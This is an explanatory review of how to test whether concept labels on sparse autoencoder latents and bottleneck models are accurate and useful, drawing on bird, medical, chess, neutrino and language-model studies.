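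Concluding that the app relied on stripes requires evidence from interventions. A concept bottleneck model does base its answer on the displayed concepts, but they may be wrong. *ReCAP* (2026) describes this problem in medical models that consult one concept at a time before making a diagnosis. In its example, three earlier methods all relied on concepts that the model had predicted wrongly. According to the paper, such errors undermine trust even when the diagnosis is correct. Even if a model displays only five findings and each is right 90 per cent of the time, all five will be right only 59 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

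Some readers draw conclusions about the world from labels. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study in which a latent labelled "mentions issues related to food safety" predicted lower restaurant ratings. If that latent also fired on complaints about slow service, a restaurant owner who trusted the label might work on food safety when slow service was the problem.

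### What to show beside a label

The app could add that, in a test on 10,000 photographs, of which 100 showed striped birds, the latent detected 80 per cent of the striped birds and 53 per cent of its firings were correct. The details of the test matter because precision depends on how common striped birds are among the photographs, and because the label may not hold for drawings or museum specimens.

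Showing users examples of errors would help too. Kerrigan and colleagues' tool lists each latent's error rate, how often it fires, a histogram of its activations, the classifier's probabilities for the top classes, and the text that activates it most. That text is unlikely to reveal errors. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares explanations that show only the top images with ones that add the lowest-activating images. It scores them by whether a language model can predict which of two new images activates the latent more. The lowest-activating images seem a weak choice for SAE latents, which are exactly zero on most inputs, so these images may be no more informative than random ones. Errors such as a streaked bird on which the latent fires and a striped gull on which it doesn't would be more informative.

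An app also cannot show every concept. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, cite a study in which people preferred to see at most 32 concepts. If the app leaves concepts out to save space, the user needs to be able to tell "not detected" from "not shown". A latent whose name failed its tests should appear as "no validated label", perhaps with examples, because even a tentative name can influence what people see in the examples.

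Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity directly into text. Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026) that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Many user studies only test whether people can see a pattern. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at visualisations of latents and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked if each was interpretable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked people to name two latents, one for tree branches and one for water, from five top images each, and kept the answers of 16 participants. People can do well at such tasks even if the pattern is weak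 evidence of what the latent represents, as the BERT annotators did with random directions.

A more useful test is whether explanations help people predict what the model will do. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants first study images with explanations and the model's outputs, then predict the outputs for new images shown without explanations.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. These explanations were not concept labels, but measuring only confidence in a study of labels could be misleading in the same way.

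Clinical studies give similar reasons for caution. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) warns of a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation makes people trust wrong advice.

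One way to test for this is to give people deliberately wrong explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test with ten cases. The researchers shuffled the factors in the explanations of recommended insulin doses, had experts check that the shuffled explanations were not accidentally plausible, and did not tell the clinicians about the shuffling. Concept labels could be tested the same way by swapping their names. If people decide equally well with the swapped names, the correct names were not helping them.

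The most direct evidence on concepts comes from a blackjack experiment by Furby and colleagues. In it, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played with a model that recommended moves. Its concepts were facts about the cards, such as the player's total. One version chose the best move 98.9 per cent of the time. The other did so only 81.3 per cent of the time because it had learned from aces and sevens in a different style.

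With the better model, players chose the best move 84.6 per cent of the time when they saw only its recommendations, and 91.0 per cent when they also saw its concepts. With the worse model, the figures were 78.1 and 81.4 per cent. The overall improvement was statistically significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.042), but each group had only about 13 players. The displayed concepts were also much more accurate than most SAE latents, at 99.8 per cent for the better model and 96.4 per cent for the worse one.

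### How a correction changes the prediction

If the learned concepts in a bottleneck model agree with the true ones, correcting a concept should usually improve the answer, because the second stage receives better information.

In most such models, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, makes use of the fact that concepts tend to occur together. The model learns a set of profiles, each a typical combination of concepts. (Park calls them latent classes, but they are unrelated to SAE latents.) Let $\pi_k$ be the probability of profile $k$ given the image, and $p_{kj}$ the probability of concept $j$ within that profile. When a user supplies values $c_j$ for a set of concepts $S$, the new probability of each profile is

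$$\pi_k' = \frac{\pi_k L_k}{\sum_l \pi_l L_l}, \qquad L_k = \prod_{j\in S} p_{kj}^{\,c_j}(1-p_{kj})^{1-c_j}.$$

Suppose a bird is equally likely to fit a dark profile or a pale one. The probability of a black crown is 90 per cent in the dark profile and 10 per cent in the pale one, and the probability of a black throat is 80 per cent in the dark profile and 10 per cent in the pale one. The model therefore starts with a 45 per cent probability of a black throat. If the user confirms a black crown, the probability of the dark profile rises to 90 per cent and the probability of a black throat rises to 73 per cent.

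Park simulated a user on CUB who always gives the recorded value, starting with the concept the model is least certain about. Five corrections raised accuracy to 96.9 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent for a model that treats the concepts as independent. Real users would probably achieve less, because the recorded values are Koh and colleagues' species-level labels. Each correction therefore partly reveals the species, and someone judging from the photograph would often answer differently.

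Park also tested what happens when users make mistakes. When a random fifth of the answers were wrong and the model treated them all as correct, accuracy averaged 82 per cent over the series of corrections, compared with 99 per cent when every answer was right. A model that allowed for mistakes averaged 94 per cent, but it had to be given the error rate. Real mistakes are also less random. For example, when a bird faces away from the camera, several concepts are hard to judge at once.

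### When true corrections make the model worse

Park ran a second comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 143 concepts proposed by a language model. It included a label-free model, whose concept values come from CLIP's similarity scores instead of present-or-absent labels. The table shows accuracy after revealing randomly chosen concepts:

| Model | No corrections | 10 concepts | 50 concepts |
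|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Independent concepts, trained on labels | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Park's model, trained on labels | 87.7% | 88.5% | 89.9% |

A factually accurate correction can make the model's answer wrong, because the second stage learns what each value tends to indicate, whatever its name. Suppose that a value named "wings" actually responds to sky. The second stage gives "bird" a fixed score of 1 and "aeroplane" a score of twice the "wings" value. For a bird in a bush with no sky visible, the value is 0, and the model correctly answers "bird". The user sees wings and corrects the value to 1. The score for "aeroplane" rises to 2, so the model changes its answer to "aeroplane".

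Misaligned concepts may not fully explain the label-free model's losses. Its second stage learned from continuous values, so corrections may also have overwritten leaked information or produced combinations absent from its training data. The other two models learned from present-or-absent values like those the simulated user supplied. Both improved, so the profiles cannot be the main reason for the difference. The "true" values were also CLIP's own labels, which Park acknowledges may not match an individual image. Even so, anyone who offers users a correction feature should first check on labelled data that true corrections improve the answers.

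### Corrections made by people

Furby and colleagues also studied 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model predicted 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and gave the right diagnosis for 70 per cent of the photographs. The doctors could move a slider for any concept and see whether the predicted diagnosis changed.

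Seven of the doctors made 93 changes to the concept values. The changes mostly maintained or improved the values' accuracy, but the model's diagnoses generally did not improve. Only 14 of the changes altered the predicted diagnosis. Doctors who made changes gave the right diagnosis 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the others.

Furby and colleagues suggest that the model relies on different concepts from the ones people use. This is plausible, but they classify 45 of the 93 changes as adjustments, for example when a doctor tried an intermediate value or changed the same concept repeatedly. A doctor who moves a slider to see what happens is not making a correction, so a worse prediction does not mean that a correction failed.

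In the blackjack experiment, 23 of the 52 players who could change concepts did so. Among players who had sliders but no saliency maps, those who used the sliders with the worse model chose the best move 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 75.7 per cent for those who didn't. With the better model, the figures were 83.8 per cent for those who used the sliders and 86.6 per cent for those who didn't. Players chose whether to use the sliders, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the overall effect on accuracy was not statistically significant.

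The doctors may have trusted the model too much. When they changed nothing, they agreed with it 81.8 per cent of the time, although it was right only 70 per cent of the time. Or they may simply have struggled with the same photographs as the model. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because the doctors never made diagnoses without the model.

Corrections may work better when the user has the best information. Furby and colleagues cite a text recommender that improved by 20 to 47 per cent when people edited its concept values, which described their own interests.

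Another approach corrects the model itself instead of one example at a time. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, train a concept model to imitate an image classifier on classes it often confuses. They automatically remove the concepts that contribute most to mistakes, then train the classifier to imitate the edited concept model. This improved accuracy by up to 2.64 per cent. Because nobody checks the concepts, the improvement is not evidence that their names are right.

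### Teaching concepts that have no names

Some useful concepts may not have a name yet. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for chess concepts that used no labels.

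AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and chooses moves by using a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues looked for sparse directions in the network's activations that separate the continuation AlphaZero prefers from worse ones. They then applied two filters.

The researchers first tested whether another network could learn each concept. For each direction, they collected puzzles, which are positions where AlphaZero's preferred continuation fits that direction. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

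The second filter, for novelty, kept a direction only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number of patterns from grandmasters' games. It removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a label. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

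| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. Given how many concepts improved and got worse, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain is still statistically significant if the concepts are independent.

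The cause of the gain is less certain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for more counterintuitive moves, although they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. The experiment with the student network controlled for general improvement, but the one with the grandmasters did not. A comparison group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before attempting the same final puzzles.

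Teachability can partly replace labels when none exist. If a student improves more on new puzzles after studying a concept's examples than after general training, the examples share something useful that can be learned from them. But this does not identify what they share. A student could learn to recognise sparrows from the top examples of the "striped belly" latent and do well on new examples chosen by the same latent. Schut and colleagues describe one of their concepts only "roughly", as manoeuvres that span the board.

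Testing teachability also does not measure precision or recall, because every puzzle is chosen to fit the concept's direction. Researchers could instead mix in similar positions that do not fit and ask the grandmasters to identify the ones that do. Their answers would produce a confusion matrix for a concept that nobody has named.

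## Deciding when the evidence is sufficient

How accurate a latent has to be depends on what happens when somebody relies on it. Suppose that acting on a firing brings a benefit $B$ if the concept is present and does harm $C$ if it is absent, while doing nothing has no effect either way. If the latent's precision is $p$, the average result of acting is $pB-(1-p)C$. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

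If a false firing does as much harm as a correct firing does good, a latent is worth acting on only when its precision exceeds one half. The "striped belly" latent has 80 correct firings and 70 false ones, so it is worth acting on only if the harm of a false firing, $C$, is less than about 1.14 times the benefit of a correct one, $B$.

The researcher has only an estimate of the precision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $C$ is nine times $B$, which puts the bar at 0.90, and that 45 of 50 firings checked on held-out data are correct. The estimate is 0.90, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.96, so the researcher has not shown that the latent meets the bar. Acting on 1,000 firings would do net harm of $1{,}100B$ if the true precision is 0.79, or bring a net benefit of $600B$ if it is 0.96. Fifty firings are too few for such a high bar, because even 49 correct ones would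 leave the lower end of the interval just below 0.90. A result like 133 correct out of 140 would raise the lower end to the bar.

Someone who cares only about the average result could act on the best estimate without waiting for the whole interval to be above the threshold. Waiting makes more sense when checking another hundred firings takes little effort, and when the latent will trigger many actions, since any mistake about its precision then affects all of them.

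An average can also hide firings that are not worth acting on. In the earlier example, raising the bird latent's threshold removed 60 weaker firings, of which only 5 were correct, and left 75 correct firings and 15 false ones. The strong firings have a precision of 0.83 and the weak ones 0.08, so it makes sense to apply the rule to each group separately.

Because precision depends on the base rate $\pi$, it helps to write the rule in terms of the hit rate $h$ and the false-alarm rate $f$:

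$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{C}{B}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

For the bird latent, $h/f$ is about 113. If $C$ is nine times $B$ and 1 per cent of photographs show striped bellies, $h/f$ would have to exceed 891 for the evidence to be sufficient. The same latent would meet the requirement in a collection where at least 7.4 per cent of the photographs show striped bellies.

The rule applies only when the latent fires. If people also act when it doesn't fire, for example by letting unflagged documents skip human review, they need a similar calculation for the misses, and recall matters as much as precision.

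### What each use requires

A label must agree with ground truth on held-out data before a researcher displays it. Readers take the label as a statement about the example, so the researcher needs to know how often it is true. The examples used to find or name the latent cannot show this, because the researcher chose the latent or the name to fit them. A wrong label can do harm even when the reader can see the bird, because many readers will not check. A label on a long document or on a model's internal state is much harder to check.

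The held-out sample must also contain enough firings. Zhang and Wang describe a hypothetical latent that fires only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of 5,000 tokens would probably contain neither, so the label "Socrates" would pass without being tested. The researcher has to search for firings and then weight the results to match ordinary data.

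Transferring a latent to new data or a new model also requires a new test on that target, because both the base rate and the latent's behaviour can change. People often transfer a latent because they have no labels for the target, but they can label a sample of its firings there, which is enough to estimate the precision used in the cost rule. If they can't do that, the label is still a hypothesis in the new setting, and they should use it only where a mistake would do little harm.

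Intervention also requires showing that the effect is larger than that of control interventions, to rule out general damage. It requires measuring side effects as well, because they are part of the harm. For example, an edit that reliably adds a smile may be worse than no edit if it also changes who the person is.

Agreement with ground truth cannot replace the intervention test. Yang and colleagues trained one latent for each of their six biographical relations, then repeated the training without parts of the objective. When they left out the part that keeps these latents uncorrelated with the others, the correct latent was still the most active of the six for 69 per cent of questions in unfamiliar wording, but raising a different latent produced the answer for that latent's relation only 5 per cent of the time. When they instead left out the part that trains the latents to predict answers,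 the correct latent was the most active for 17 per cent of questions, the chance level, but interventions succeeded 72 per cent of the time, at a much greater strength.

The second result suggests that a latent can be useful for adding a concept even if it detects the concept poorly. To remove a concept, the researcher needs both kinds of evidence, because setting a latent to zero changes nothing where it does not fire. If the latent has a recall of 0.80, zeroing it misses a fifth of the cases where the concept is present.

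Zhang and Wang call their criteria for interpretable latents necessary but not sufficient for causal use, because a latent's effect also depends on how later layers use it in a particular context and for a particular outcome. They recommend checking the latents that supply the largest share of the activation before using an SAE for attribution or intervention, since misreading one of these distorts a large part of the explanation.

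### The IceCube neutrino study

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) applies most of these tests to a single model. The model, PolarBERT, is built for IceCube, a telescope made of light sensors deep in the Antarctic ice that record flashes produced when neutrinos interact there. PolarBERT converts the light pulses from one event into a summary of 256 numbers. A final component, the direction head, uses only this summary to estimate where the neutrino came from, so information cannot bypass an intervention on the summary. The events are simulated, so the true directions are known.

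Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these summaries, of which 16 are active per event on average. They chose its settings without using any concept labels. They divided a million events into five sets with no overlap:

| Share of events | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 75% | Training the SAE |
| 10% | Checking its reconstructions |
| 7% | Finding candidate latents |
| 6% | Testing the candidates |
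| 2% | Interventions |

A latent that matched a concept by luck in the third set therefore had no advantage in the fourth.

The main concepts describe an event's quality. Some pulses are flagged "auxiliary", which means the detector did not record them in full and they are more likely to be noise. In a "clean" event, flagged pulses make up less than 5 per cent of both the pulses and the electric charge, a measure of the light recorded. In an "auxiliary-dominated" event, they make up more than 90 per cent of the pulses and more than 80 per cent of the charge.

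The researchers fixed their rules before each held-out evaluation. To become a primary candidate, a latent needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the discovery events and had to survive every matched comparison that the data allowed. These comparisons matched events on properties such as the number of pulses, the total charge and the true direction. The researchers then tested the same latents on the fourth set without reselecting or tuning anything. They put latents that survived the matching but had an AUROC below 0.75 in a separate "secondary" category.

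The table shows some of the results on the discovery events:

| Latent | Concept | Fires on | AUROC | Lowest AUROC after matching | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Clean | 13.9% | 0.913 | 0.818 | Passed |
| 1006 | Clean | 8.7% | 0.698 | 0.699 | Secondary |
| 946 | Clean | 1.4% | 0.601 | 0.510 | Failed |
| 973 | Clean | 40.6% | 0.561 | 0.561 | Failed |
| 195 | Auxiliary-dominated | 49.3% | 0.832 | 0.827 | Passed |
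| 261 | Auxiliary-dominated | 2.4% | 0.661 | 0.642 | Failed |

Latent 946 shows why top examples are not enough. Among the 1 per cent of events that activated it most, clean events were 15 times as common as in the data overall, almost the same ratio as for latent 640. A researcher who looked only at those events could easily have named it "clean", but after matching, the latent identified clean events no better than chance.

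Only latents 640 and 195 passed in full. On the test events, latent 640 had an AUROC of 0.911, or 0.787 after the strictest matching. For latent 195, the figures were 0.840 and 0.854. Most of the other latents did not correspond to any concept the researchers tested. The researchers found 207 latents whose average activity rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's vertical angle, but none passed the matched controls.

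No latent in this SAE tracked an event's depth in the ice. A second SAE, trained on an earlier layer, had a depth latent with an AUROC of 0.986, which hardly changed after matching. So a concept that lacks a good latent in one layer may have one in another.

The researchers also tested latents 640 and 195 by editing the input. Adding artificial auxiliary pulses lowered the activation of latent 640 and raised that of latent 195, as expected from their labels. Randomly removing pulses also lowered the activation of latent 640.

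### What the model's outputs depend on

Latent 640 is also more active for bright events than for dim ones, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues call it "bright-clean". Setting it to zero increased the average error in the estimated direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for removing control latents that fire about as often. Writing values typical of clean events into auxiliary-dominated ones also had no meaningful effect. For comparison, replacing the whole summary with its average changed the estimated direction by about 56 degrees.

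The information could have been spread over many latents, so the researchers also removed 194 latents that tend to be less active when more of the pulses are auxiliary. This changed the error by only 0.02 degrees. An inaccurate SAE cannot explain these results either, because replacing the summary with the SAE's reconstruction changed the direction by only 0.65 degrees.

A large effect shows that a latent matters, but it doesn't establish what the latent should be called. Latent 973 had failed validation, yet setting it to zero increased the error by 15.0 degrees for bright clean events and 10.9 degrees for dim ones. Its average activation rises with an event's total charge, which suggests the name "brightness", but it could barely separate individual high-charge events from low-charge ones (AUROC 0.53). Both raising and lowering its activation made the estimate worse. If the direction head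 simply used the latent as a measure of brightness, it would be surprising for the error to be lowest at exactly the latent's natural value. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the latent supports a well-formed summary.

They then trained a second component, the uncertainty head, to predict the size of the direction error from the same summary. This time the bright-clean latent mattered. Removing it raised the predicted value, $\log(1+\text{error in degrees})$, by 0.31 on average, far more than the matched controls did. An increase of 0.31 multiplies one plus the predicted error by about 1.36. The increase makes sense, because an event that no longer looks bright and clean should be harder to reconstruct.

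The same latent can matter to one output and not another, so a claim that "the model uses this latent" is incomplete unless it names the output. The researchers built the uncertainty head because they expected it to need this information, and they describe the result as a positive control. It shows that their interventions can detect an effect when there is one, which makes the lack of effect on direction more convincing.

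The results were less consistent when they trained three more SAEs with different seeds:

| | SAE 1 | SAE 2 | SAE 3 | SAE 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean latent passed every matched control | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Auxiliary latent passed every matched control | Yes | No | None found | No |
| Change in direction error without the bright-clean latent | +0.034° | +0.029° | −0.039° | −0.011° |
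| Change in predicted log error without it | +0.310 | +0.193 | +0.295 | +0.612 |
| Change in direction error without the latent like 973 | +13.5° | +14.8° | +11.6° | +14.6° |

The bright-clean latent's effects replicated in all four SAEs, although its effect on the uncertainty head varied threefold. The auxiliary latent passed validation only in the first SAE, which was also the only one where its effect on the uncertainty head passed the researchers' threshold. So the evidence that the model represents "bright-clean" is fairly good, while "auxiliary-dominated" describes one latent in one SAE. The latent that failed validation had the most consistent effect on direction.

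### Weaknesses of the rules

Fixing a threshold in advance prevents researchers from adjusting it to suit the results, but it does not make the threshold right. The AUROC threshold of 0.75 is a convention, not a requirement of neutrino astronomy. In matched comparisons, the bright-clean latent in the second SAE failed with an AUROC of 0.740 and its counterpart in the third SAE passed with 0.781, although the two scores hardly differ.

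The thresholds for interventions have the same problem. One condition for calling a latent causal for direction was that removing it increased the error by at least 0.05 degrees. The median error is about 51 degrees, so a latent could meet this condition and still make no practical difference. The low threshold does not weaken the negative result for the bright-clean latent, but a positive result would have needed a larger effect to be interesting.

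AUROC is also lenient for rare concepts, as the metric tests showed. Other figures from the study illustrate how much this matters. Clean events were 15.4 times as common among the events that most activated latent 640 as they were overall. Their share of those top events cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they make up at most 6.5 per cent of the data. The latent fires on 13.9 per cent of events, so at most 47 per cent of its firings can be on clean events. By the same reasoning, at most 11 per cent of latent 195's firings can be on auxiliary-dominated events.

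These latents can have high AUROCs because the tests compare opposite extremes. For latent 640, the main test compared bright, clean events with dim, strongly auxiliary ones. Most events lie in between, and many of them also activate the latents. The labels describe what makes each latent more active, but activation alone is weak evidence that an event belongs to the class. Someone who wants to select clean events should use a higher threshold and measure precision on all events.

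The matching rule also has a gap. It requires a latent to pass every comparison that the data allow, so an impossible comparison does not count against the latent. For latent 195, matching on the number of ordinary pulses left no usable pairs, because that number almost determines whether an event is clean or auxiliary-dominated. The study therefore cannot establish whether latent 195 responds to auxiliary pulses or to a lack of ordinary ones.

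It would be better to derive each threshold from the intended use. An astronomer who uses a latent to discard events can estimate the harm of losing a good event and of keeping a bad one, then work out the precision required. For a claim about what the model represents, there may be no such harms to weigh. In that case, reporting the agreement, its uncertainty and the results for every seed is more informative than reporting only whether the latent met the threshold.

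### When a label fails

If the false positives or misses have something in common, narrowing the name or changing it in some other way may fix the problem. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues narrowed "clean" to "bright-clean" after finding that latent 640 separated bright from dim events within the clean class, with an AUROC of 0.821. The new name is a hypothesis, so it needs a test on examples that weren't used to choose it. It also shouldn't have too many exceptions, because a name with enough of them can fit any set of firings but can't help anyone predict the next one.

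If a latent is precise but misses many cases of a concept, a small group of latents may cover it together. The researcher then has to test the group as a whole, because the false positives of its members add up.

Sometimes it is best to leave a latent unnamed. Latent 973, for example, has a large effect on direction that replicates across seeds, but the obvious name for it, "brightness", is wrong. The researchers can still record what happens when they change it, and leaving it unnamed is less likely to mislead people than calling it "brightness".

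A linear probe is often better than a single latent for detecting a known concept. In the neutrino study, a probe on the full summary separated events with large errors from those with small ones with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed validation for this task. Keeping the 20 per cent of events with the smallest errors predicted by the uncertainty head reduced the median error from 51.3 to 3.2 degrees, and selecting events with the probe instead reduced it to 3.4 degrees. The bright-clean latent alone was not effective for this selection, partly because it fires on only 14 per cent of events and so cannot rank the rest.

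The probes also showed why some concepts had no latent. The probes could predict several measures of an event's shape, but this information was spread widely across the SAE. For most of these measures, they needed between 128 and 256 of the 1,024 latents to reach 90 per cent of the performance achieved with all of them.

*Position* gives a reason why probes have an advantage over SAEs. An SAE's latents are computed from the model's activations, so they cannot contain more information about a concept than the activations do. They could still make the information easier to learn from a few examples, but the large comparisons of SAEs and probes did not find this. A probe needs the same checks for confounding as a latent, because it can also learn to recognise a correlated concept, such as sparrows instead of stripes.

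The simplest alternative for adding a known concept to a language model's output is to ask for it in the prompt, and prompting did best in AxBench. *Position* suggests that prompting works well because developers train these models to follow instructions. Prompting is not an option for a model like PolarBERT, or for someone who wants to find out what a latent does.

### Training latents with labels

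When a concept is important enough, researchers can use labels during training so that a particular latent or direction represents it. They choose the name before training, instead of naming a latent after the model has learned it.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, show how few labels this can take in a very simple case. They trained small networks to convert a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five new numbers and then reconstruct the colour from these. Each colour's internal representation $\hat{z}$ has a length of 1, and one term in the training objective keeps different colours from crowding together. For examples labelled "red", another term adds a penalty of

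$$1-\hat{z}\cdot v_{\text{red}},$$

where $v_{\text{red}}$ is a direction chosen before training. The penalty is zero when the representation points exactly in that direction. Only about 83 of 96,064 training examples had the label, less than 0.1 per cent.

The researchers knew where red would be, so they could remove it without searching for it. Subtracting the red component from the representation raised the reconstruction error for pure red from 0 to 0.28, while the errors for lime, purple and grey stayed at zero. Permanently deleting the weights for the red dimension worked less well, raising the error by 0.33 for red but also by 0.34 for cyan, because nothing had stopped other colours from using that dimension. They then trained new networks with extra terms that pushed all the examples away from the red dimension, while the labelled ones were still pulled towards it. In the network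 they selected, deletion affected red and left cyan intact.

These figures come from the best networks. Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each experiment and reported in detail on one that affected red most selectively. Across all 60, permanent deletion was noticeably less consistent than subtraction. Fraser and Wielopolski expect language to be harder, since similarity between concepts depends on context and people disagree about labels. Information in a language model might also bypass the anchored direction through other connections. The method has to shape the network during training, so it cannot explain an existing model.

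Yang and colleagues' method, AlignSAE, trains the SAE while keeping the language model frozen. They first train the SAE in the usual way, then reserve one latent for each of the six relations and leave 10,000 free. In the second stage, the objective rewards the SAE for activating the correct reserved latent, keeping the reserved latents uncorrelated with the free ones, and making the answer predictable from the reserved latents alone.

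On questions worded differently from the training questions, the correct reserved latent was the most active 91 per cent of the time. Raising another latent could switch the answer. For example, raising the "university" latent made the model answer a question about a person's birth date with the name of that person's university. Such switches succeeded 85 per cent of the time at a moderate strength but only 23 per cent at five times that strength. In many of the failures, the model gave the right kind of answer but for the wrong person.

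Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match comes from the training and does not necessarily reflect how the model organises these relations. A successful AlignSAE latent therefore shows that the information is available and usable at that point in the model, but not that the model has a "birth city" unit. The researchers also tested only GPT-2, mostly on artificial biographies. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) goes further and trains only a decoder, with the concepts fixed in advance.

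*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to image models. Each named concept, such as "beard", has a score for whether it is present and a map of where it is. A separate set of unlabelled latents captures what the named concepts leave out, so the SAE can still reveal unexpected concepts. The labels come from two other models, one that judges whether the concept is present and one that marks its location. Ding and colleagues warn that errors in these labels carry over into the concepts. The maps also make the method less suitable for concepts without a clear location, such as an overall texture.

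To test whether the scores control the output, the researchers changed the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" in photographs where a model had misclassified a person's gender. Raising the scores corrected many errors for men, and lowering them corrected errors for women. The scores can therefore influence the output, but this method can't be used to repair the model, because the researchers used the right answer to decide whether to raise or lower the scores. They also changed the scores only for photographs the model had got wrong, so the test could not measure how many correct answers the same changes would spoil.

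He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, use supervision only after training an ordinary SAE on an image generator. They learn which latents to change in order to add a concept such as a smile, with CLIP judging whether the edited image fits the description. To measure side effects, they use classifiers for the target attribute and for unrelated ones:

$$\text{Editing Precision Ratio} = \frac{\text{average change in the target attribute}}{\text{average change in the other attributes}}.$$

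For smiling, editing with the single best latent had a ratio of 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the best of five other editing methods. The lead was much smaller for other attributes, such as "young" (1.82 against 1.69). With only 32 images per attribute and widely varying results, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

The ratio is a useful summary of side effects, but it has two weaknesses. An edit that changes almost nothing can still have a high ratio, so researchers should also report how much the target changed. And because the formula ignores the direction of the change, an edit that removes smiles could score as well as one that adds them.

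CASL's latents are much better for editing than for detection. A classifier using only the best latent for a concept was 66 to 76 per cent accurate on balanced data, where guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. With 16 latents, accuracy rose to between 82 and 99 per cent. Changing one latent may therefore be a good way to add a smile, but displaying "smiling" whenever that latent is active would often mislead people.

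Training with labels makes a good match more likely, but the match still needs testing. Concept bottleneck models also learn from labels, and many still infer a bird's attributes from its species. Anyone with enough labels to train a latent could also train a probe, which is simpler and often sufficient for detection. The extra work of training a latent is easier to justify for intervention. In a harder version of Yang and colleagues' task, a probe identified the relation almost perfectly, but AlignSAE's latents were better at switching the answer.

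### Using latents to find unknown concepts

All these alternatives require someone to name the concept first. *Position* argues that SAEs are most useful when nobody can do that. For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on a news headline without having an explanation in mind. In work that *Position* describes, researchers trained an SAE on representations of headlines, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions became hypotheses about which properties of a headline attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and people rated them as more helpful.

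An unreliable latent does less harm here because the researcher can stop using it once it has suggested a concept. If the description is "surprise", people or a language model can label the headlines for surprise directly, and the researcher can check whether those labels predict clicks. A latent that misses half of the surprising headlines would be a poor detector, but it could still lead to the right hypothesis. *Position* contrasts this with detection and steering, where the latent's errors directly affect the result.

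The same approach has revealed unexpected patterns in the human judgements used to train language models. *Position* cites a study that used SAE latents to find which properties of a response predict that people will prefer it. The study found cases in which people often preferred toxic responses, a pattern few researchers would have thought to test for.

*Position* acknowledges two objections. Some researchers think that the most important problems, such as controlling what a model does, involve known concepts, so success at discovery does not justify more work on SAEs. Others think that the distinction understates the value of SAEs, since better methods have made them more competitive for known concepts as well. The work on selecting latents for steering partly supports the second view.

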